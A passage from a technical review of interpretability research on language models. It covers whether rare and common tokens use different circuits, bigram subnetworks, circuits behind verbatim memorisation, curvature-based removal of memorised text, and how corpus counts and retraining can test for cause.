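For each prediction, they worked backwards from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then sorted the attention heads by role. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, while specialised heads contributed mainly to the names, the answers of one relation or the answer of a single fact. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads dominated at first and were the most stable, with a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to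 the next. Heads that contributed mainly to a single answer kept their role only 48% of the time.

The overlap between the single-answer heads in the last snapshot and those in the final model was 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. More than two-thirds of the training took place between those two points, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the heads were changing constantly. The MLP blocks looked much steadier. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect their method, because each block contains thousands of neurons and a large unit is more likely to look general.

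If this account is right, a relation could keep a high causality score while the heads that contribute to its answers change, so a stable LRE is weak evidence for a stable circuit. The evidence about the heads is also limited, because Hakimi and colleagues traced contributions without patching, and a head can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it.

The model reached 80% accuracy on relations whose answers are mostly places after 104 billion tokens, but needed 293 billion for relations whose answers are people's names. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose between. They tracked the roles of components but didn't correlate them with how often each subject and answer appeared together. Another possible reason for the gap is that place names appeared more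 often with their subjects. Batch Search can count pairs up to any checkpoint, so a researcher could compare place and person facts whose pairs had appeared equally often. If the person facts still took longer to learn, the number of candidates would be the better explanation.

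## Testing whether rare and common tokens use different circuits

Common facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency, so it is hard to isolate the effect of frequency by comparing them. The copying task described earlier, in which a model completes A B C D … A B C with D, makes this easier because a researcher can swap common tokens for rare ones without changing the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to test whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare tokens.

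### An earlier result on copying

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. If such heads do the copying, the model's copying accuracy shouldn't depend on how often the tokens occur in the corpus.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested whether token frequency affects how accurately the Pythia models complete repeated patterns. They used ten-token patterns, with ten random tokens between each pattern and its repeat. They thought counting tokens in the corpus would take too much computing, so they estimated frequency from each token's position in the tokeniser's vocabulary. Later entries tend to be rarer because the tokeniser merges the most common character sequences first. Accuracy fell for later entries in every model, with a correlation of −0.70 in the 1.4B model and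 −0.76 in the 12B model.

In tests of earlier checkpoints, the ability to copy appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens into training, and it appeared first for tokens near the start of the vocabulary. The gap then narrowed, but stopped narrowing after about 20,000 steps.

Vocabulary position is a crude measure of frequency, though, because any stretch of the vocabulary mixes whole words with fragments such as "struction". The models copied common whole words better than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, even the early entries that should be among the most frequent, so something besides frequency was affecting accuracy.

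### Choosing the tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues started from their counts of Pythia's own tokens, which closely match how often each token appeared in training for the standard Pythia models they tested. They dropped the rarest 1% and the most common 1% of whole-word tokens, then split the rest into five frequency bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The ranges below are calculated from their published limits and a corpus size of 300 billion tokens.

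| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | Occurrences in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.37–1.3 | 110,000–390,000 |
| Low | 1.3–4.4 | 390,000–1.3 million |
| Medium | 4.4–15 | 1.3–4.6 million |
| High | 15–53 | 4.6–16 million |
| Very high | 53–186 | 16–56 million |

Even the rarest of these tokens occur over 100,000 times, so the results don't show how a model handles a token that appears only a few hundred times in its training data.

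To control for capitalisation and length, the researchers kept only lowercase whole words and matched the mix of word lengths across the top four bands, which left 703 tokens in each. The very low band had only 97 lowercase words, so they analysed it separately without length matching. A control condition drew tokens from all four matched bands in proportion to frequency.

Each prompt has 21 tokens: five to remember, the target, ten distractors, and the first five again. Frequency had little effect on accuracy in the four models from 160M to 1.4B, which scored at least 92.9% in every frequency band. Only the 70M model showed a significant effect, with accuracy rising from 30.1% in the low band to 67.0% in the very high band. Niu and colleagues measured only 45–60% for the 160M model on similar prompts, so the details of how the prompts are built evidently matter a lot for small models.

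### How ACDC prunes a model

The researchers extracted the circuits with ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023), an algorithm that treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each connection from one component to a later one is an edge. The 70M model has 1,324 edges and the 1.4B model has 80,581.

1. ACDC starts with every edge in place and runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupt one. In this study, the corrupt prompt had random tokens from the same band in place of the repeated five.
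2. It takes an edge near the output and replaces the activation that passes along it with the one from the corrupt run.
3. It measures how much further this moves the output from the full model's, using the KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
4. It works backwards through the model until it has tested every edge.

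The condition for deleting an edge is

KL(without the edge) − KL(with the edge) < τ

The formula in the paper leaves out the subtraction. But the finished circuits had KL divergences more than 100 times larger than τ, so the algorithm must have compared the increase in KL divergence with τ.

Which edges ACDC keeps can depend on the order in which it deletes them and on slight differences in the set of prompts. Suppose edges X and Y carry the same information. If ACDC deletes X first, little changes because Y is still there, but Y is then essential and stays. If it deletes Y first, it keeps X instead.

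The researchers chose the threshold τ for each model using the control condition, then applied it to every band, so different thresholds couldn't explain a difference between bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time. Across five models and five conditions, this produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the band it came from. In all five models, deleting only the circuit left at most one correct answer in 225.

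### Circuits that look specialised

Rarer tokens had larger circuits in all four of these models. In the 1.4B model, ACDC kept 3.2% of the edges (about 2,600) for the low band and 2.5% (about 2,000) for the very high band.

The circuits also contained different edges. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either one. In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.366. With one circuit per band, this would suggest that rare and common tokens use largely separate circuits.

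But circuits from the *same* band overlapped by only 0.385.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The difference between the two overlap columns is statistically reliable in every model. Frequency therefore influences which edges ACDC keeps, but explains very little of the variation.

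### Moving circuits and activations between bands

If rare tokens need their own circuit, a circuit extracted from common tokens should fail on them. On average, circuits did almost as well on other bands as on their own (last two columns of the table).

The paper also reports this result as a "transfer efficiency". The researchers started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added a band's remaining edges, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. For the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was 81% for the 70M model and at least 93% for the other models.

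The paper describes the added edges as specific to one band. However, in every model, the increase on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably include some that several bands share, and the ratio restates the accuracy figures rather than providing separate evidence.

Transfer between frequency bands was also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the lower-band circuits are larger and contain many of the higher-band circuits' edges. That would mean rare tokens need a larger circuit rather than a different one. Repeating the comparison with circuits pruned to equal size would test this more directly.

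The edges common to all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. These majority sets still vary between bands, with an overlap of 0.656 in the 1.4B model, so they are not quite a shared core. The set common to all five conditions does contain the expected copying heads: all those classified as induction heads in the 1B model, and seven of eight in the 410M model.

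**Swapping internal states.** The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, put it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always late and was the last layer in two of the four models. By then the model has mostly found the answer, so the test shows that rare and common answers end up in the same format but is weaker evidence about how earlier layers found them.

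EAP-IG, an extraction method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients, chose largely different edges from ACDC, but its circuits also had no consistent advantage on their own frequency band. The largest advantage was 4.6 percentage points.

A small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained in the ACDC circuits and was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers suspect it is an artefact of replacing activations with ones from a corrupt prompt, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But using zeros also removed nearly all accuracy in models of 410M and above, leaving little to compare. With average activations, the advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant. Some weak specialisation is therefore possible.

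The researchers also applied each model's output step to each of its layers to see when its prediction settled. Predictions settled later for rare tokens in every model, by about 6% of the depth of the 70M model and 29% of the depth of the 1.4B model. The cause is unknown. A circuit can apparently do the same job for rare and common tokens but take more layers to finish with rare ones.

### Scoring single edges or whole components

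These comparisons use edge-level evaluation, which restores only the connections that ACDC kept. The more common practice, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, restores everything a component sends. The 85-point inflation mentioned earlier comes from the strict core of the 1.4B model, which scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the 70M model, the difference was 22 points.

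With source-level scores, an incomplete circuit already looks nearly perfect, so a researcher can't test whether the other edges help one band more than another. Those edges stay on the list of differences between the circuits and are easily mistaken for specialised parts. Edge-level scores show how far the incomplete circuit falls short of a perfect score, so a researcher can check which edges close that gap, and for which bands.

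### A second task and a known difference

Copying random words is an unusual task for a language model, so Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement. The model had to choose "is" or "are" when another noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. For example, "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are" because the subject is "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb. They could match length for three frequency bands.

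Circuits again worked nearly as well on other bands, with a transfer efficiency of 94–99%. The own-band advantage was at most 1.9 points and statistically significant only in the 410M model. But rarer subjects didn't consistently produce larger circuits, and the asymmetry between low and high bands reversed in four of the five models. Those two patterns may therefore be specific to the copying task. The researchers didn't repeat the swaps of internal states or the source-level comparison here.

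The small transformers mentioned earlier, which copied or used a memorised table depending on a cue, provide a way to check whether these tests would detect separate mechanisms. Seven of the ten trained models learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

The results for these six were very different from those for the frequency bands. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, it chose the right answer over the wrong rule's answer only 58% of the time, little better than guessing. The extra edges for one rule did not help on the other.

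The control is an easy case, though, because its two mechanisms use different kinds of component. The test might miss a subtler separation between mechanisms inside a large model.

### What the tests could have missed

ACDC keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If rare and common tokens use the same edge at different positions, a transferred circuit keeps it at both, which makes the two mechanisms look more alike than they are. A check of the positions where shared edges mattered found slightly larger differences between frequency bands than between repeated runs. The differences were tiny, but the check relied on estimated importance and didn't extract a separate circuit for each position.

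Circuits built from whole components also can't show differences inside a component. Rare tokens could depend on different neurons in an MLP block than common tokens do, while using the same edges into and out of it. A 2025 study by Liu, Wang and Li found groups of neurons involved in processing rare tokens, scattered through MLP blocks that all tokens share. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features might reveal such a division, but nobody has yet shown whether they vary less from run to run than circuits built from whole components.

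Three runs per condition gave good statistical power (at least 0.89) to detect the differences in overlap in four of the five models. For models with 1 billion parameters or more, the researchers recommend at least five runs per condition.

### Comparing circuits across frequency bands

A difference in circuit structure that follows corpus counts is only a reason to investigate further. Before treating it as evidence of separate mechanisms, a researcher needs repeated extractions and a transfer test:

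1. Extract several circuits from each frequency band, using fresh prompts each time, and compare the overlap between bands with the overlap within them.
2. Run every circuit on the other bands' prompts with edge-level evaluation. Report each direction separately, because an average can hide a circuit that works on common tokens but not on rare ones.
3. Repeat the comparison with another way of replacing activations, and check that the circuits still work well enough for the result to mean something.

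The analysis should also compare circuits within a single model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled all five models, circuit size correlated at 0.96 with the share of a circuit's edges common to every condition. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between models rather than token frequency.

### The same task in three models

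Circuits found in Pythia may not carry over to other model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small networks in each layer.

One of the four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy:

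| Heads removed | What they attend to | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | The token that followed an earlier match | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | The correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | The repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models preferred the correct name to the repeated one on at least 99.6% of prompts, but a different kind of head mattered most in each. The other tasks involved comparing years, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and remembering which person lives in which city. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had both the same most important kind of head and a similar effect from removing it. This slightly overstates the result, because previous-token heads mattered most for the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, and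 removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

Attention patterns were sometimes a poor guide to a head's role. In Pythia, removing the five heads that looked most relevant to the city task raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

Xu removed whole heads from one finished checkpoint per model, so these results don't show which connections matter or when they formed. The results also can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and chance. In Xu's earlier experiments with a small model, changing only the random seed changed which heads did the induction.

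Xu's study did not include corpus counts. To add them, a researcher would first have to establish what text OLMo 1B trained on, because Xu lists its training data only as "DCLM-aligned". For a claim about frequency, it makes more sense to find the circuit separately in each model and count tokens in that model's own corpus. The researcher can then check whether the relationship with frequency is the same across models, even if the heads differ.

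## Testing for components that store n-gram statistics or memorised text

Corpus counts are the natural way to test two possible explanations of why a model produced a particular token. One is that some part of the model stores which tokens tend to follow which, as an n-gram table does. The other is that the model has memorised the whole passage and is reproducing it.

### A bigram model inside a transformer

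Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained transformers for a small set of weights that would act as a bigram model, predicting the next token from the current one alone, when all the other weights were set to zero. They tested Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters and several GPT-2 models.

Their method multiplies each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask, to minimise

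cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's probabilities) + λ × average mask value

The first term measures how badly the masked model matches the bigram probabilities. The second penalises keeping weights, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The method gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, so each weight ends up either removed or intact. It does not mask the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors into scores).

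Chang and Bergen compared predictions by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. In all eight models, the best subnetwork's surprisals correlated with the bigram model's at 0.96 or more, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The match stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959. The first MLP block held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model.

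Removing this subnetwork did about as much damage as removing a larger one chosen to preserve the model's overall predictions. The models then only repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

These weights matter, but removing them hurts predictions too broadly to show that they store bigrams. Removing a table of word pairs should mainly hurt predictions that depend on common pairs. The weights may do something more basic, such as converting the current token's vector into a form that later layers can use. Consistent with this, the first layer rotates activations sharply towards the model's output, and the subnetwork reproduces much of that rotation.

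A comparison with untrained models raises another doubt. For these figures, Chang and Bergen set λ to zero, which lets a subnetwork keep about half the weights:

| Version of Pythia 1B | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.632 |
| Best subnetwork | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork of an untrained model | 0.896 |
| Best subnetwork of an untrained model given the trained embeddings | 0.986 |
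| Trained embeddings alone | 0.628 |
| Trained embeddings joined by a fitted linear map | 0.936 |

Random layers did as well as trained ones when given the trained embeddings. Much of the bigram information must therefore come from the embeddings or from the mask search itself. Even a sparse mask can hold some of it, because choosing 1.4 million weights out of 805 million can encode about 15 million bits. Chang and Bergen accept that their method might be too strong a probe, and they don't claim that the full model makes bigram predictions in its early layers. Their best reply is that 38% of the weights in the sparse Pythia 1B subnetwork are also in the subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's overall predictions, which is 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

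The masks were trained and tested on OSCAR, a collection of web text, and the paper doesn't state outright where the bigram probabilities came from. One pass over Pythia's own training tokens would provide exact counts. These would probably differ little from the existing estimates for common pairs, but they would allow two stronger tests. A researcher could leave some first words out of the mask search and check whether the subnetwork's predictions after those words still match the bigram counts. They could also compare how much removing the subnetwork harms predictions for pairs that are frequent, rare or absent in the training data.

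### Earlier work on neurons and rules

In 2024, Voita and colleagues reported that some MLP neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta, each respond to a few specific n-grams. Larger models had more of these neurons, according to the summary in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. No public infini-gram index covers OPT's training mix, but in a model with a searchable corpus, a researcher could check whether n-grams that have dedicated neurons are more frequent than similar n-grams that don't.

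Also in 2024, Nguyen took each token in a test text and looked for a rule, built from n-gram counts in the training corpus, that gave the same top prediction as the model. The rules matched up to 68–79% of top predictions, depending on the dataset and how he chose the rule. Some of this agreement comes from picking the best rule separately for each token, since a large enough set of rules will often contain one that fits. The counts already came from the model's training corpus, so a larger index wouldn't change the result. Showing that the model uses these rules would take evidence from its internals, because a rule can match a model's output without describing how the model produced it.

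### Longer n-grams as training proceeds

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* tracked these statistics through training. It covered 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer architectures. The n-gram counts came from infini-gram's index of the Pile and a new index of OpenWebText, the two corpora used to train the models.

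The study used a rule called Stupid Backoff to handle n-grams that never occur in the corpus. If a five-word sequence is missing, the rule drops the first word and multiplies the shorter sequence's estimate by 0.4. For example, if the last word follows the previous three words 3% of the time, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012.

During training, the models' predictions came to resemble word frequencies first, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. Larger models' predictions later moved further away from the shorter n-grams. A regression on a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities when its fit peaked early in training. It explained at least half at every point after the first steps.

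This doesn't show that the models store n-grams. N-grams describe English fairly well, so any good predictor of English will agree with them to some extent, however it works. The regression also gave word frequency a positive weight on top of the 5-gram probability. The study interprets this as a bias towards common words, but word frequency may partly correct for noise in the 5-gram estimates for rare sequences.

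Swapping the two corpora hardly changed the fit. This is reassuring if you need average statistics for ordinary English and have no matching index, but it also means you can't tell from a good fit which corpus a model learned from.

A model's outputs can also change before the component behind them does. In Pythia 1B, Chang and Bergen found the best bigram subnetworks at around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the model was already losing its bigram statistics.

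### N-grams in the prompt

Induction heads can also produce predictions that look like n-gram statistics, but they derive these predictions from the prompt. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that a two-layer version of the circuit can use partial matches, whereas the usual account has induction heads copy only after an exact match.

The first layer gives each position a copy of the k tokens before it. The second compares the latest k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier token, and gives that earlier token a weight of

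e^(β × number of matching tokens)

where β controls how much exact matches count for. A token's predicted probability is its share of the total weight.

Suppose k = 2 and a prompt ends in "old copper". Earlier in the prompt, "roof" followed "old copper" once and "wire" followed "new copper" three times. If e^β is 10, "roof" gets a weight of 10² = 100 and "wire" gets 3 × 10 = 30. If we ignore tokens with no match, the probability of "roof" is 100/130, or 77%. If e^β is 2, the weights are 4 and 6, and "wire" becomes more likely.

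A special token at the start of the text can add a small constant to every token's total, so no token gets a probability of zero. Older n-gram models used the same trick. D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens and found the predicted attention patterns. They didn't test models trained on natural text.

A corpus index can help a researcher test whether a component uses bigram statistics from the corpus or from the prompt, although it cannot supply the prompt's own counts, which differ for every prompt. Suppose "wire" is by far the most common word after "copper" in the corpus, and the researcher writes a prompt in which "roof" follows "copper" several times. After another "copper", a component that stores corpus bigrams should still promote "wire", while an induction head should promote "roof".

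### Sorting prompts before comparing circuits

To test for recitation, a researcher can give the model the start of a passage, have it continue by always choosing the most probable token, and check whether it reproduces the rest. Looking up the whole passage, start and continuation together, then gives four groups:

| | Passage occurs in the corpus | Passage has a count of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the expected continuation | May be recall | Computed, or learned from similar text |
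| Model gives another continuation | In the training text but not recited | Not in the corpus and not predicted |

For a passage with a count of zero, the expected continuation could be the rest of a newly written text or the correct answer to a problem. It also helps to group the passages that do occur by number of copies, such as 1–9 and 10–99.

The most informative comparison is between the two groups in the top row, because the model succeeds in both. The prompts should be similar in length, topic and model confidence. If the same components matter equally in both groups, recall is a poor explanation for the model's success on passages in the corpus. Studies more often compare recited passages with passages that the model fails to reproduce. This comparison confuses memory with predictability, because a model is more likely to complete a predictable passage whether or not the passage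 was in the training data.

### A circuit that starts recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) took about 16 million passages from the Pile's Wikipedia section and split each into 50 tokens of context and 50 of continuation. GPT-Neo-125M, a small model trained on the Pile, reproduced 4,047 of the continuations perfectly. They then shortened each of these contexts until the model's output diverged from the original.

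They used EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the previous section, to look for two circuits. To find the circuit that starts recitation, they paired a shortened context with a similar one that leads to a different token. For example, after a sentence about a South Korean fencer, the model predicted "who" where the original has a full stop, but after a similar sentence about a sprinter, it predicted the full stop. To find the circuit that continues recitation, they used two prompts that differed only in their last word. One described a man as "a Pakistani field", which the model continued with "hockey", and the other as "a Pakistani politician", which it continued with "who".

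The starting circuit had 141 edges (0.43% of the model's) and the continuing circuit only 14. Corrupting the starting circuit also stopped the model from continuing a memorised passage, cutting its next-token accuracy from 97% to about 13%, and disrupted recitation of computer code, where accuracy fell from 78% to 9%. The continuing circuit worked much less well on the starting task, with a faithfulness of 0.41. Making the model recite was harder than stopping it, and in other kinds of text neither circuit raised accuracy above about 24%.

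A simpler explanation for the 14-edge circuit is that it only passes on the last word. "Hockey" often follows "field", whatever the text is about, so this could produce the same result. The circuit would then be closer to a bigram component than to a memory of one article. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit, and both circuits failed when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages.

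They labelled a passage as memorised if the model reproduced its continuation from the training set, but didn't count how many copies of the passage the set contained. The public index of the Pile could supply those counts, which might change the conclusion. The published examples are mostly short biographies of athletes that follow a template, so the model may be able to complete them without having stored the individual pages. A researcher could check this by counting each passage with and without the athlete's name. The supposedly new continuations also need checking. The hockey player in the example has almost the same name as Fazal-ur-Rehman, a well-known Pakistani politician, so "politician" may also come from the training text.

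### Attention heads in six model families

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from six families on passages from their own training data. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Larger models memorised more, but the rate differed up to 100-fold between families. It was nearly 10% for StarCoder, a family trained on code, and lowest for the first OLMo models.

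The researchers then removed attention heads one at a time and measured how much the recited text changed. In OLMo 2 7B, the most important fifth of heads for two memorised sequences overlapped by 82% when both sequences came from the same source, such as code or Wikipedia, and by 22% when they came from different sources. The overlap expected by chance is 11%. In most models, fewer than 2% of heads were important for more than 90% of the sources. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads may be involved in memorisation itself.

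However, they ranked heads only on memorised sequences, and a head that matters for all text would also rank highly. A corpus search could find control sequences that the model predicts equally well but that never appear in the corpus. If the same heads ranked highest on those, they wouldn't be specific to memorisation.

Chen and colleagues used infini-gram to measure the average frequency of the tokens in each sequence. Memorised sequences tended to have more frequent tokens, though some sequences of rare tokens were memorised and some of common tokens weren't. Token frequency is a poor guide to how often the model saw a sequence in training, because an ordinary sentence made of common words may occur once in the corpus, while a licence notice full of rare words may occur thousands of times. Counting whole sequences could therefore change this result considerably.

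### Removing memorised text from the weights

In a later study at Goodfire, an interpretability company, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in a model's weights (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). Curvature here means how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the error rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights there stops the model from reciting the passage.

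Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that this pattern reverses when the loss is averaged over many texts. A direction used for only one memorised passage doesn't affect the loss on most other texts, so the average loss is nearly flat along it. The average loss stays curved along directions used for many texts. Deleting the flat directions should therefore remove memorised passages and leave general abilities mostly intact.

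The edit works on one weight matrix, W, at a time.

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model, and record the activations that enter W and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the activations, vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions of the gradients, uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The estimated curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ.
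4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

The researchers edited MLP blocks in three of OLMo 2 7B's 32 layers. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for passages from Dolma and to 16.1% for historical quotations. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
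| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A Dolma passage counted as recited only if the model got 48 tokens in a row right. If the edit gave each token an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the model would still recite only about 3% (0.93⁴⁸) of the passages. The same error rate would lower scores far less on questions with one-token answers. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

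Curvature may not be essential, either. The researchers tried an edit based on singular value decomposition, which deletes the weakest components of a matrix without measuring curvature. In the 7B model it worked about as well as the curvature-based edit, leaving 3.0% of the Dolma passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The activations provide better evidence for the curvature account. In one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

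The labels came from a sample of 1,000 Dolma passages and 512 quotations that the model could complete. For the quotations, the model's output had to match the last eight tokens. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues report no occurrence counts for either set. Looking up the passages in the OLMo 2 index would confirm that the model had trained on them. It would also show whether the model is more likely to still complete a passage after the edit if the corpus contains many copies of it.

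Common facts seemed to survive better than rare ones. Accuracy barely changed for countries and their largest cities, but fell by 78% for companies and their chief executives. The frequency ranking came from earlier work on linear maps in the first OLMo model, and it reflected how readily each relation became linear, not exact counts. Counts from OLMo 2's own corpus would make this a much better test.

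Corpus counts could also help explain arithmetic errors. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether its method of calculating depends on narrow, precise directions in the weights. A researcher could take equally hard sums that the original model gets right and sort them by how often they occur in the corpus. If the edit damaged the common sums but not those with a count of zero, memorisation would be the better explanation.

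### Why counts can't settle the matter alone

A zero count rules out only exact copies in the indexed text, not paraphrases or text from a later training stage. A sentence with a zero count can also contain patterns that are familiar to the model. All the test sentences in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* had a count of zero in both corpora, yet simple statistics explained at least half the variance in the models' predictions.

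A model may be able to work out an answer that also appears often in its training data, so a high count doesn't prove that the model recalled it. The sequence "2, 4, 8, 16, 32" must be very common, but a model that can double numbers could continue it without having memorised it. "7, 14, 28, 56, 112" is probably much rarer, and "37, 74, 148, 296, 592" may not occur at all. If the same components matter equally for all three, the model is probably doubling. If one component matters only for the first, it may hold the memorised sequence.

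The model could also use both methods at once. Removing only the memorised sequence or only the doubling circuit might then leave the output unchanged, so the researcher would also have to remove both together.

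## Changing the training data to test for cause

Corpus counts and patching can't show why training produced a component. Frequent terms tend to appear in more varied contexts, alongside other frequent terms and in cleaner text, so even if a component's behavior closely matches term frequency, the cause may be something else.

Four designs go further, listed here from cheap to costly:

| Design | What the researcher compares | What it can show | Main weakness |
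|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints around a burst | A component before and after an unusually high number of exposures | Whether changes follow exposure | Natural bursts are small |
| Statistical adjustment | Strings with different counts that are otherwise alike | The size of an effect | Assumes that every confounder is known |
| Continued training on edited text | Two copies of one checkpoint, trained on different text | The effect of the edited text at that stage | Earlier exposure remains |
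| Retraining from scratch | Whole training runs | Whether the component forms at all | Cost, which usually limits it to small models |

### Waiting for a burst

A Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the 1,000 steps between two checkpoints cover 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its training. A phrase with 600 copies should appear about four times in that interval, though now and then it will appear twelve times by chance.

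If the developers shuffled the training text, the timing of a burst of copies of a phrase doesn't depend on how famous the phrase is. A researcher can therefore compare the change in a component's response to that phrase with the change for similar phrases that had no burst. An index in training order, such as one built with Tokengrams, gives the token position of each copy, and dividing that position by 2.1 million, the number of tokens per step, gives the training step.

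This needs no training, but eight extra copies may be too few to have a visible effect. The copies may also come from one long document, in which case the rest of that document has a burst too. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia suit this design because they come with 4,000 intermediate checkpoints and entity labels for the text.

### Adjusting for confounders

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate causal effects without any retraining. They drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects, and used it to work out which confounders, Z, they had to hold constant. The estimate then comes from the backdoor formula:

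P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where do(X) means setting X deliberately instead of just observing it.

Here is an invented example. A component promotes the right answer for 82% of frequent pairs and 48% of rare ones, a gap of 34 points. But 80% of the frequent pairs appear in varied contexts, compared with 20% of the rare ones:

| | Varied contexts | Narrow contexts |
|---|---|---|
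| Frequent pairs | 90% | 50% |
| Rare pairs | 80% | 40% |

If there are as many frequent pairs as rare ones, half of all pairs have varied contexts. The adjusted figures are 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%, so the gap shrinks to 10 points.

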